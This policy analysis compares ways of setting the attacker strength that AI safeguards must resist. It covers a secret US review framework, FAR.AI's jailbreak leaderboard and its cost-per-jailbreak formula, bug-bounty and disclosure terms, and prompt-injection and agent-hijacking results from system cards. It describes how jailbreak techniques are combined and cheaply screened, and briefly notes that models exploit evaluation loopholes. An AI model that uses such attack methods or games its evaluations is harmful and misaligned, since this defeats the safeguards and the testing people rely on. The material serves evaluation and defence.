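None of this determines how strong an attacker a model's safeguards should withstand. The order's benchmark measures what a model can do, so whether a model is covered does not depend on how strong its safeguards are. The benchmark covers only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no details on safety testing and that the Commerce Department already had a voluntary programme for evaluating models before release.

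Some specialists still saw the order as a foundation. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, a policy institute, called the classified benchmarks and the process for identifying covered models important steps toward managing risk more systematically. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that any workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark to detect when a model has become dangerous. Both points are fair, since an authority has to know what a model can do before it can decide who must be kept from misusing it. But someone still has to make that decision in a way that others can check.

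### A framework the public can't read

The White House announced on August 3 that its AI framework was finished but wouldn't disclose its contents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but most developers of open-source models had not, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

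Two days after the announcement, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would exempt "open" models. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If any of these models are capable enough to be dangerous, the exemption undermines the argument for a common standard, because it leaves out the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

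The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce key documents.

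Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an October 30 letter in which the government said it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. One was a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." Another was a draft executive order from May. The government cited the draft as its record of the framework's legal authority and withheld it on grounds that include attorney-client privilege. The other 28 were mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The earliest of these 28 is dated June 25, so the government was already clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

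The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that protects classified national security information. This is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. Either officials classified some of it later or the earlier description was incomplete. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, lists what the public still doesn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

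Conner makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the order ruled out mandatory approval, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Conner concludes that these steps together create a licensing system, though no single one does, because every developer has seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government.

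Commentators on the right had reached the same conclusion earlier. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI announced its limited launch, the writer recalls predicting that the order would lead to involuntary licensing. There is good evidence that OpenAI waited for permission, but it is less clear what would have happened if it had refused. "Licensing" may be too generous a word, since applicants for a licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

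Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to one administration doing this alone and in secret. Such an administration could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

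The risk of abuse weakens the claim that a public authority will represent the people who bear the harm. The NSA breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence and also helps defend American ones, so the agency that decides which models are dangerous also has uses for a model that is good at hacking. The EU's rules on independence, separation of duties and peer review address such conflicts of interest, but the American order has no similar rules. This is a serious objection to the American system, but not to public authority in general.

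### Secret attackers and published ones

An authority that keeps its assumed attacker secret makes it hard for companies to prepare. A developer told only that a test exists may build the wrong defenses. If it knew it had to stop a trained biologist with six months to spare, it could hire such people to attack its model and fix what they found. Without the test transcripts, a developer also can't contest a bad result, for instance by showing that a grader counted harmless replies as successful attacks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a broader concern that combining a classified threshold with export controls takes the question of who may use these models out of open political debate.

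Publishing everything has its own drawbacks. If a regulator published its test prompts, developers could train their models to refuse those prompts and little else. A published attacker also goes out of date. For example, a rule that named an older Gemini model as the attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This suggests that an authority could publish its threat model and keep only the test prompts secret. It could announce that safeguards must hold for three months against five people with biology degrees and a current AI model, without revealing what those people will type. Real attackers would learn little from the announcement. There is a better case for secrecy about hacking benchmarks, because the tasks might reveal vulnerabilities that the NSA knows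 about, but that doesn't explain why the public can't know what kinds of model the framework covers.

Keeping the prompts secret won't stop every form of gaming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model can do this without having seen the questions. Tests by developers and outside evaluators have the same problem, so it doesn't count against public authorities in particular. But a government's approval might give people more confidence in a misleading result.

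EU law uses phrases such as "state-of-the-art cyberattacks," whose meaning changes as attackers improve. This keeps the law current without new legislation, but somebody has to keep deciding what the state of the art is. Legislators could write the general description and let an agency revise the details every few months, for instance by replacing "a current AI model" with the name of a specific model. The history of the Article 15 standards suggests that European institutions would struggle to work that fast.

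To revise a threat model that often, governments need people who understand both attackers and AI, but they have trouble hiring them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico in June that the Trump administration hadn't hired the experts the work requires. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," PYMNTS reported. Michelle Nie of the think tank CNAS (2026) questioned how CISA, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, would carry out its larger role under the order with a smaller budget.

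Under the Cybersecurity Act, EU countries must give their certification authorities adequate resources, but this duty alone doesn't produce experts. More practically, the act allows a national authority to let an accredited body issue certificates at the high level, either by approving each one or by delegating the task in general. The authority needs enough experts to set the attacker's strength and check the work, but it doesn't have to employ everyone who carries out the attacks.

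## The case for letting independent evaluators decide

Outside testers already attack frontier models for companies and governments. Some propose to go beyond the attacks that others specify by attacking every major model under the same conditions and publishing what it costs to break each one. Nobody would then have to agree on how strong an attacker to assume, because a hospital buying a chatbot and a government worried about biological weapons could each apply its own threshold to the same list.

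FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, makes the case for independent evaluators in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms, by comparing a new model with the previous one. This shows whether the model has improved, but it doesn't let a buyer compare companies. FAR.AI also expects attackers who fail with one model to try others, so it thinks everyone's security depends largely on the least secure capable model that attackers can reach. It suggests that governments could require a minimum level of robustness in public contracts and spend their limited testing budgets on the models that do worst.

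### How FAR.AI tested four models

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, reported tests of flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. They started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for instance by presenting it as a gap to fill in a fictitious technical handbook.
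- 21 additions strengthen the attack, for instance with a persona or an appeal to false authority.
- 17 transformations disguise the request, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The attacks covered 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are dangerous whatever their stated purpose, and the other half are requests with obvious harmful intent.

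Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the team narrowed down the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

1. Every combination tried 8 of the domain's goals and needed to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors tried 24 goals that they hadn't seen in the first stage and needed 12 successes.
3. The remaining combinations tried all 72. One that succeeded on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

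A reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if three automated graders agreed that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. The team also had people label 600 replies from slightly earlier tests. The graders missed 23.6% of the replies that people considered successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others, so the published counts are probably too low. This criterion is much stricter than counting every reply that isn't a refusal, but looser than GAO's because nobody checked whether the instructions were accurate.

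Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's smaller set of hand-picked combinations contained 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. A hand-picked combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to work on Grok, and about 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

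The red-teamer and the random draws did best in nearly the same domains, which suggests that the red-teamer mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Newer models weren't always safer. The red-teamer's set produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

### The price of a jailbreak, factor by factor

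Counting jailbreaks doesn't tell a buyer what an attacker would have to spend. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost for someone who has FAR.AI's toolkit, tries combinations in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. With their default settings, the formula is

Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × D

The price of one request, c, is an average based on the developer's charges and the amount of text the model reads and writes.

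The expression in square brackets is the average number of requests the attacker sends per combination. A sensible attacker first screens each combination with 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. Combinations that pass get the full test of 103 requests, which includes the first 8. The share that passes is s. If 5% pass, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75, or about 13 requests, while an attacker who skips the screen sends 103 for every combination. The screen rarely rejects a good combination, since one that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing.

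A sample of 103 is the smallest that can distinguish a true success rate of 75% from one of 85%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a rate of 75% and a 20% risk of missing a rate of 85%. An attacker who cared less about certainty could use a much smaller sample.

The attacker expects to go through N ÷ W combinations, where N is the number tested and W is the sum of their estimated chances of passing both the screen and the full test. If 1,000 combinations have chances that add up to 10, the attacker expects to go through 100. The team first adjusts the measured success rates, giving no credit at 50% or below and full credit at 90% or above, so a combination that worked on exactly 75% of requests adds only about 0.36 to W.

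D corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful combinations share no distinctive techniques. If ten equally good jailbreaks each overlap by half with all the others, D is 5.5. If all ten are the same idea presented differently, D is 10.

This last factor is hard to justify as part of a price, because someone who draws combinations at random finds one of ten working jailbreaks equally fast whether or not the ten are alike. It makes more sense as a measure of how exposed the model is, because a developer can fix ten versions of one idea with a single patch.

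Suppose a request costs 5 cents, 5% of combinations pass the screen, N ÷ W is 100 and D is 2. By the formula, an attacker who screens would pay about $128, while one who doesn't screen would pay $1,030 for the same jailbreak against the same model.

The team's estimates for the two models that broke show the same effect. The team rates a model's safeguards in a domain as weak if the cost is below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above $5,000.

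| Model and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, attacker screens | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screening | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacker screens | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

Biology is missing because neither model had a universal jailbreak there. Gemini's chemical safeguards are weak against the attacker who screens and moderate against the one who doesn't, while its cyber safeguards are moderate against the first and strong against the second. A buyer who required at least $1,000 in every domain would reject Gemini based on the first attacker's row and accept it based on the second's, although the model and the test data are the same. The attackers differ only in whether they screen, which is a simple way to save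 money that most people would pick up within a day.

The ranking is much more stable than the labels. Timm and colleagues tried screens of 1 to 30 requests, and Gemini's median cost across the five domains ranged from $285 to $979. Grok's ranged from $122 to $323 and was always lower than Gemini's. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok was easier to break than Gemini, and that both were easier to break this way than the other two models, but it is weaker evidence that any of them meets a dollar threshold.

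### Headline averages and the $14,200 floor

The headline figures in the summary of the team's technical report are lower, at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The team calculated these averages by dividing its total spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies that it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The averages spread the cost over dozens of jailbreaks, including near-duplicates. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to pay for the whole search that leads to it, and for enough testing to trust it.

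The two methods can even give different results for where a model is weakest. Grok's average in the cyber domain is $24. FAR.AI called cyber Grok's weakest domain when it announced the leaderboard, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. FAR.AI also said that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The technical results don't support this, because $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

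For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leaderboard lists the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search as "more than $14,200." This is based on the reasoning that if 1,000 random combinations contain no universal jailbreak, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average. But even when the expected cost is $14,200, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding before spending half that.

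The same $14,200 appears for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including biology for Grok and Gemini, and for both types of attacker. The formula would normally give a lower figure for a model with cheaper requests or for an attacker who screens, so it is safer to treat $14,200 as a common floor than as a measurement of any one model. FAR.AI compares this floor with Grok's $58 average when it says costs vary "over a hundredfold". The floor is 69 to 139 times Grok's costs and 24 to 46 times Gemini's in the table's figures for the attacker who screens.

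Above all, the floor applies only to random draws from this pool of fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and one of the leaderboard's authors, also co-wrote an article five days after its launch. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Other testers have also succeeded against Fable 5.

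The price also leaves out the red-teamer's wages, the work of building the toolkit and the cost of replacing accounts that a developer closes. Some of these omissions make the models look easier to break than they are. FAR.AI says the figures measure difficulty and aren't market prices.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI sets a threshold of its own rather than leaving the choice entirely to buyers and governments. Together with the leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably let an attacker get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet this standard.

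Timm and colleagues accept that it is difficult to say exactly how robust a model should be, but they think a minimum is much easier to set, because some developers already use defenses that stop these attacks and have described them publicly. A model that fails to meet this minimum is vulnerable to attacks its developer could have prevented. Meeting the minimum doesn't certify a model as secure, because other attacks may still work.

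This approach reverses the effect of competition on safeguards. Developers' own policies let them take rivals' weaker protections into account, while FAR.AI compares every company with the best-defended ones. But the standard depends on a few companies continuing to invest in these defenses, since FAR.AI could hardly call a defense normal practice if its leading users dropped it.

The claim that other developers could catch up has independent support. In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at AISI, attributed the recent gains in robustness to deliberate investment by companies. AISI's testers had seen little sign that models became hard to jailbreak just by getting smarter.

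Developers can prepare for a fixed list of attacks, just as they could for a regulator's published prompts. Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted copy of the results before publication so that the companies could fix the problems. A better score next time might reflect a broad improvement or just patches for these 67 techniques. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to update the standard, which should help.

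The standard also does not measure usefulness. All 360 goals are harmful, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would score perfectly in the chemical domain. A hospital choosing a chatbot would need a second test to measure how often the chatbot refused its doctors' questions.

### Hours, gaps and rates

The strength of an attack can be measured in time as well as dollars. AISI's team has used the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The earlier one took about 10 minutes to break, using a public attack the team already knew, and the later one took more than seven hours. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours.

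Expert hours account for attackers who learn from each failure, which the leaderboard's prices don't. Developers can also use them directly to estimate expected harm. But the number of hours depends on who is attacking and what they have learned from previous models, so another team couldn't easily reproduce it. Davies, whose team had broken every model it had tried, called expert hours "a pretty rough metric" and said that AISI was working on better ones.

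MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much less safe a model's replies become under attack. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) define the "resilience gap" as the share of safe replies to ordinary test prompts minus the share when the same prompts include well-known jailbreaks. They suggest an organisation could set a maximum gap for each type of hazard before releasing a system, which is close to letting buyers choose their own threshold.

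A model with a small gap isn't necessarily secure. Suppose one model's share of safe replies falls from 99% to 80% under attack, while another's falls from 75% to 65%. The second model has the smaller gap, 10 points versus 19, but it is less safe before and after the attack. Goel and colleagues also report grades for each condition, which would reveal this. Buyers can't use the results yet, because the draft version covers only models with downloadable weights and doesn't name them.

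The security company Gray Swan reports how often a single attempt succeeds, using attacks from public contests with cash prizes. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate for chemical weapons is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. These models are newer than the ones on FAR.AI's leaderboard. But even for the same models, these rates wouldn't contradict the leaderboard's zeros, because a single break is much easier to achieve than a jailbreak that works on 75% of a domain.

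Boreiko and colleagues reported the computing power their attacks used, which other researchers can reproduce exactly. This measure works well for automated attacks, but it would barely count a clever idea that a person types into a chat window.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating the jailbreaks themselves. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a system similar to CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, that rates a jailbreak by what the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The rating could help a developer decide what to fix first, but a buyer can't learn from it how long it would take to find the next jailbreak.

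Choosing the unit is part of deciding how strong the attacker is assumed to be, because these measures don't convert neatly into one another. A threshold of five expert hours and one of $5,000 spent on automated search might rank the same two models differently, since defenses that recognise known tricks do better against automated search than against an expert looking for something new.

### Access and confidentiality

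The case for independent evaluators assumes that developers can't influence the results. FAR.AI had a good deal of freedom because it tested the models through paid interfaces any customer can use. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A developer that disliked its ranking would have grounds to close the tester's account.

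FAR.AI also tests models before release for many frontier developers, so it may be ranking companies it works with. Anthropic and OpenAI, which came out on top, are also the only frontier developers that Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. However, bias in the grading is unlikely to explain the result. When people checked the automated graders by reading 200 randomly chosen replies from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreaks. The difference between none and hundreds is also too large to be explained by small errors.

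Testers who use developers' official channels have less freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants must sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications." Anthropic's forbid participants from disclosing even fixed problems without its consent. It isn't clear that a participant may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. The developers also grade the severity of each report, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to grade it low. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, says developers dispute the severity of its findings and decide for themselves when to fix them.

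Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta offer less, excluding jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has since shown that openness is possible with its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

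Barton-Cooper and Gleave want dangerous details to stay confidential and confidentiality for the rest to expire. They also propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports about any model, grade them by one public set of rules, alert every affected developer and publish how long each took to respond. A similar body has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Moving the grading from developers to a clearinghouse would do more for evaluators' independence than a longer list of disclosures.

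Closer access brings other restrictions. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The agreements, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let the assessors study unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers can at least know that information is missing.

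Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Apollo Research had warned that month, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such assessments "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. The agreements also focus on a different danger, which is how models behave during training and inside the company. None of the four has the job of deciding how strong an outside attacker OpenAI's safeguards must withstand.

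Government testers need permission too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary.

### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce, another of OpenAI's four assessors, discloses its funding unusually clearly in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It is a nonprofit that had carried out no paid evaluations as of November 2026. It took no money from AI developers themselves in 2025, but 32% of its revenue that year came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The donors have no control over its findings, and staff with a significant financial interest in a developer can't evaluate that developer's systems. These rules are sensible, but they can't remove the worry that Transluce may hesitate to offend the people who provide more than a third of its income.

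Transluce designed its policy to fit AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its checklist has a question on whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but none on whether they recently did or soon will. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the employment question was "No." He cites METR's own disclosures, so the conflict wasn't secret, but a reader who relied on the checklist would have missed it.

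He also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

Evaluators' need for future access is the hardest problem to regulate. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited to test the next model, and no disclosure form can record the fear of that. Fixed funding and a legal right of access would help, but only a government could guarantee both, so a public authority would again have a role.

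### Evaluators also choose an attacker

Even an evaluator with secure funding and full access has to decide what to simulate. The Frontier Model Forum says that in open-ended assessments, outside parties use methods "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor." FAR.AI chose an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, draws from a fixed pool, screens with 8 requests and wants a 75% success rate. It also chose goals that can't be rephrased to look innocent, which leaves out people who break a plot into harmless-looking questions. The test also doesn't cover improvised follow-up questions like those GAO's investigators used.

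FAR.AI published these choices, along with the effect of changing several of them. A reader who objects to the 8-request screen can look up the result for 3 or 30 requests. Developers usually disclose less than this, and the American government has disclosed far less about its classified benchmark. The techniques are available only to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, so an ordinary buyer can't rerun the test with a different attacker. FAR.AI has good reason to restrict access, since a full list would help people who want to misuse the models.

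Some evaluators are cautious about how much authority their results should carry. In an early statement of its approach, AISI called the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.

Published prices are most useful to people whose thresholds fall within the range the evaluator measured. A company that wants to keep out casual misuse can learn from the leaderboard that two of the four models are poor choices. A government worried about a group with $1 million to spend learns much less, because the measurements stop at $14,200 and the group could afford attacks that FAR.AI didn't try.

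## How results change with attempts, access and the definition of success

The choice of attacker would matter less if results against a weak attacker predicted results against a strong one. Worst-case testers say such results don't, while realists think most operators can learn what they need from a test against ordinary attackers. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 help settle this disagreement because they vary the number of attempts, the tester's access or the definition of success while keeping much else the same.

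### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Suppose an attack on an AI assistant works 1% of the time. If every try has an independent 1% chance, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. But the 1% could also come from differences between tasks. If the attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the other 99, an attacker who tries every task 100 times still succeeds on only 1% of them. Testing each task once would give a success rate of about 1% in both cases.

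Most real systems fall somewhere in between. If p is the average success rate for one try, the share of tasks that break within k tries lies between p and

1 − (1 − p)^k

On Gray Swan's tracker, the single-attempt attack success rates for chemical weapons were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The share of tasks broken at least once in 100 attempts could range from 1.4% to 76% for Astra and from 5.7% to 99.7% for Neon. The low end applies if each task either always breaks or never does, and the high end if all tasks are equally hard. The single-attempt rates therefore can't show which model would better resist a persistent attacker.

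An attacker who learns from failures can also exceed the upper limit for repeating a fixed attack. In the Google DeepMind tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the attacking model broke 13% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries and 34% within 320. Repeating a fixed attack 320 times could have raised the rate to about 26% at most, so the attacker probably improved as it went, unless chance inflated the difference.

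The single-attempt rate is still the right figure for some threats, such as a malicious instruction on a public web page that many AI agents read. If a million agents read the page and the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, it would hijack about 1,000 of them, whether or not the successes cluster in certain tasks. Someone trying to break into one company's assistant cares more about whether any of 100 attempts will work.

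### The agent-hijacking study of January 2025

An early government study, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, measured the effects of better attacks and of repeated attempts separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, ran the tests. Hijacking here means prompt injection against an agent, a model that can use tools such as email. The target was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted the attacks already in the AgentDojo benchmark.

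Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI wrote new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, Slack and banking environments that the testers hadn't designed them for. A company willing to accept a 20% success rate would have passed the model if it had tested only the old attacks, but failed it after testing the new ones.

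CAISI also repeated attacks aimed at five actions, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25, so some attacks must have been much harder than others.

The average also combined trivial and serious harms. Attempts to make the agent download and run a malicious program often succeeded and could enable further attacks. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that its consequences make it worth defending against.

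### Prompt injection in the 2026 system cards

Developers now publish some results by number of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is especially detailed. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was meant for the general public.

Gray Swan tested this model and two others with attacks that had worked on several models in its public contests. On the first attempt, the attacks had a success rate of 0.1% against each model. Within 100 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Rounding may have hidden an initial difference, since true rates of 0.05% and 0.1% would both appear as 0.1% and could reach 4.9% and 9.5% after 100 attempts.

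Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each scenario. The table compares the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded with the share expected if every scenario were equally hard to attack. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet row comes from CAISI's study, and the other rows are for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected share broken if equally hard | Actual share broken |
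|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hijacking | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 200 | 59% | 20% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 58% |
| Mythos 5, computer use | 0.82% | 200 | 81% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

In every row, failures cluster in certain scenarios, so the formula that assumes all scenarios are equally hard overestimates how much repeated attempts alone help an attacker. Reporting only the rate per attempt would be just as wrong. Mythos 5's failure rate in coding was only 0.45% per attempt, but attacks succeeded at least once in one scenario out of five.

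Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately permissive towards the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know the exact target, and repeated attempts may expose them. But the coding test was lenient towards the model in one respect, because Shade had trained against older models before it attacked Mythos 5. An attacker trained against Mythos 5 might have done better.

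Results also vary with the setting, even for the same model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February, resisted all the attacks in a coding test with 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended thinking, attacks worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

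OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two measures of prompt injection whose results look quite different. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In a separate test with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

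The number of attempts can't explain the whole difference. At a failure rate of 0.21%, 15 attempts would succeed at most 3.1% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks must have been more effective against Astra than OpenAI's were. Failures fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. OpenAI trained Astra against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and the internal test also uses GPT-Red's attacks, so Astra has probably improved most against the kind of attack in that test. Gray Swan's result is therefore a better indication of how Astra would perform against an attacker OpenAI didn't build.

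For jailbreaks, OpenAI also plots results against the attacker's budget. The attacker can respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is close to what the worst-case school asks for, although it tests the model without the filters around it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreak severity and robustness to misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. The separate paper by Kurakin and colleagues gives the figures for how Argon's resistance to prompt injection falls with more queries.

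Nobody can rank the three companies from these numbers. Anthropic's 4.8% is for 100 attempts with one set of attacks, OpenAI's 8.5% is for 15 attempts with another, and Google DeepMind's 34% is for an attacker that made 320 queries and learned from them.

### Testing the model or the product

Access determines which layers a tester can attack. Anthropic's tests of models that use a web browser show that a difference in access can reverse a ranking. Professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 simulated environments, and each attack had ten attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that worked, with extended thinking on.

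| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards in use in June | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
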